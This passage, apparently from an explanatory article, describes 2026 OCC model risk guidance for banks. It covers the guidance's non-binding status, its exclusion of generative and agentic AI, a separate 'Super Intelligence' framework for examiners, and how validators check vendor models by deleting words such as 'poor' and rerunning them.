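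The guidance is also not binding. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. It still covers other AI models, including SVMs and convolutional text classifiers. A bank that replaced its complaint SVM with a large language model would move that task outside the guidance, but would still be expected to choose suitable controls. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave examiners a separate framework, named after the US administration's new term for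 AI. The OCC (2026) confirms in a footnote that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks.

The April guidance also covers models that banks buy from vendors, who may withhold the code or the method. Sound practice still includes understanding the model's design and conceptual soundness. A surrogate is most tempting for these models, and recording which model produced each finding is most important. If only the surrogate highlights "poor" in a review, the validator can delete the word and rerun the vendor's model. A lower complaint score would be direct evidence that the vendor's model relies on the word in that review.
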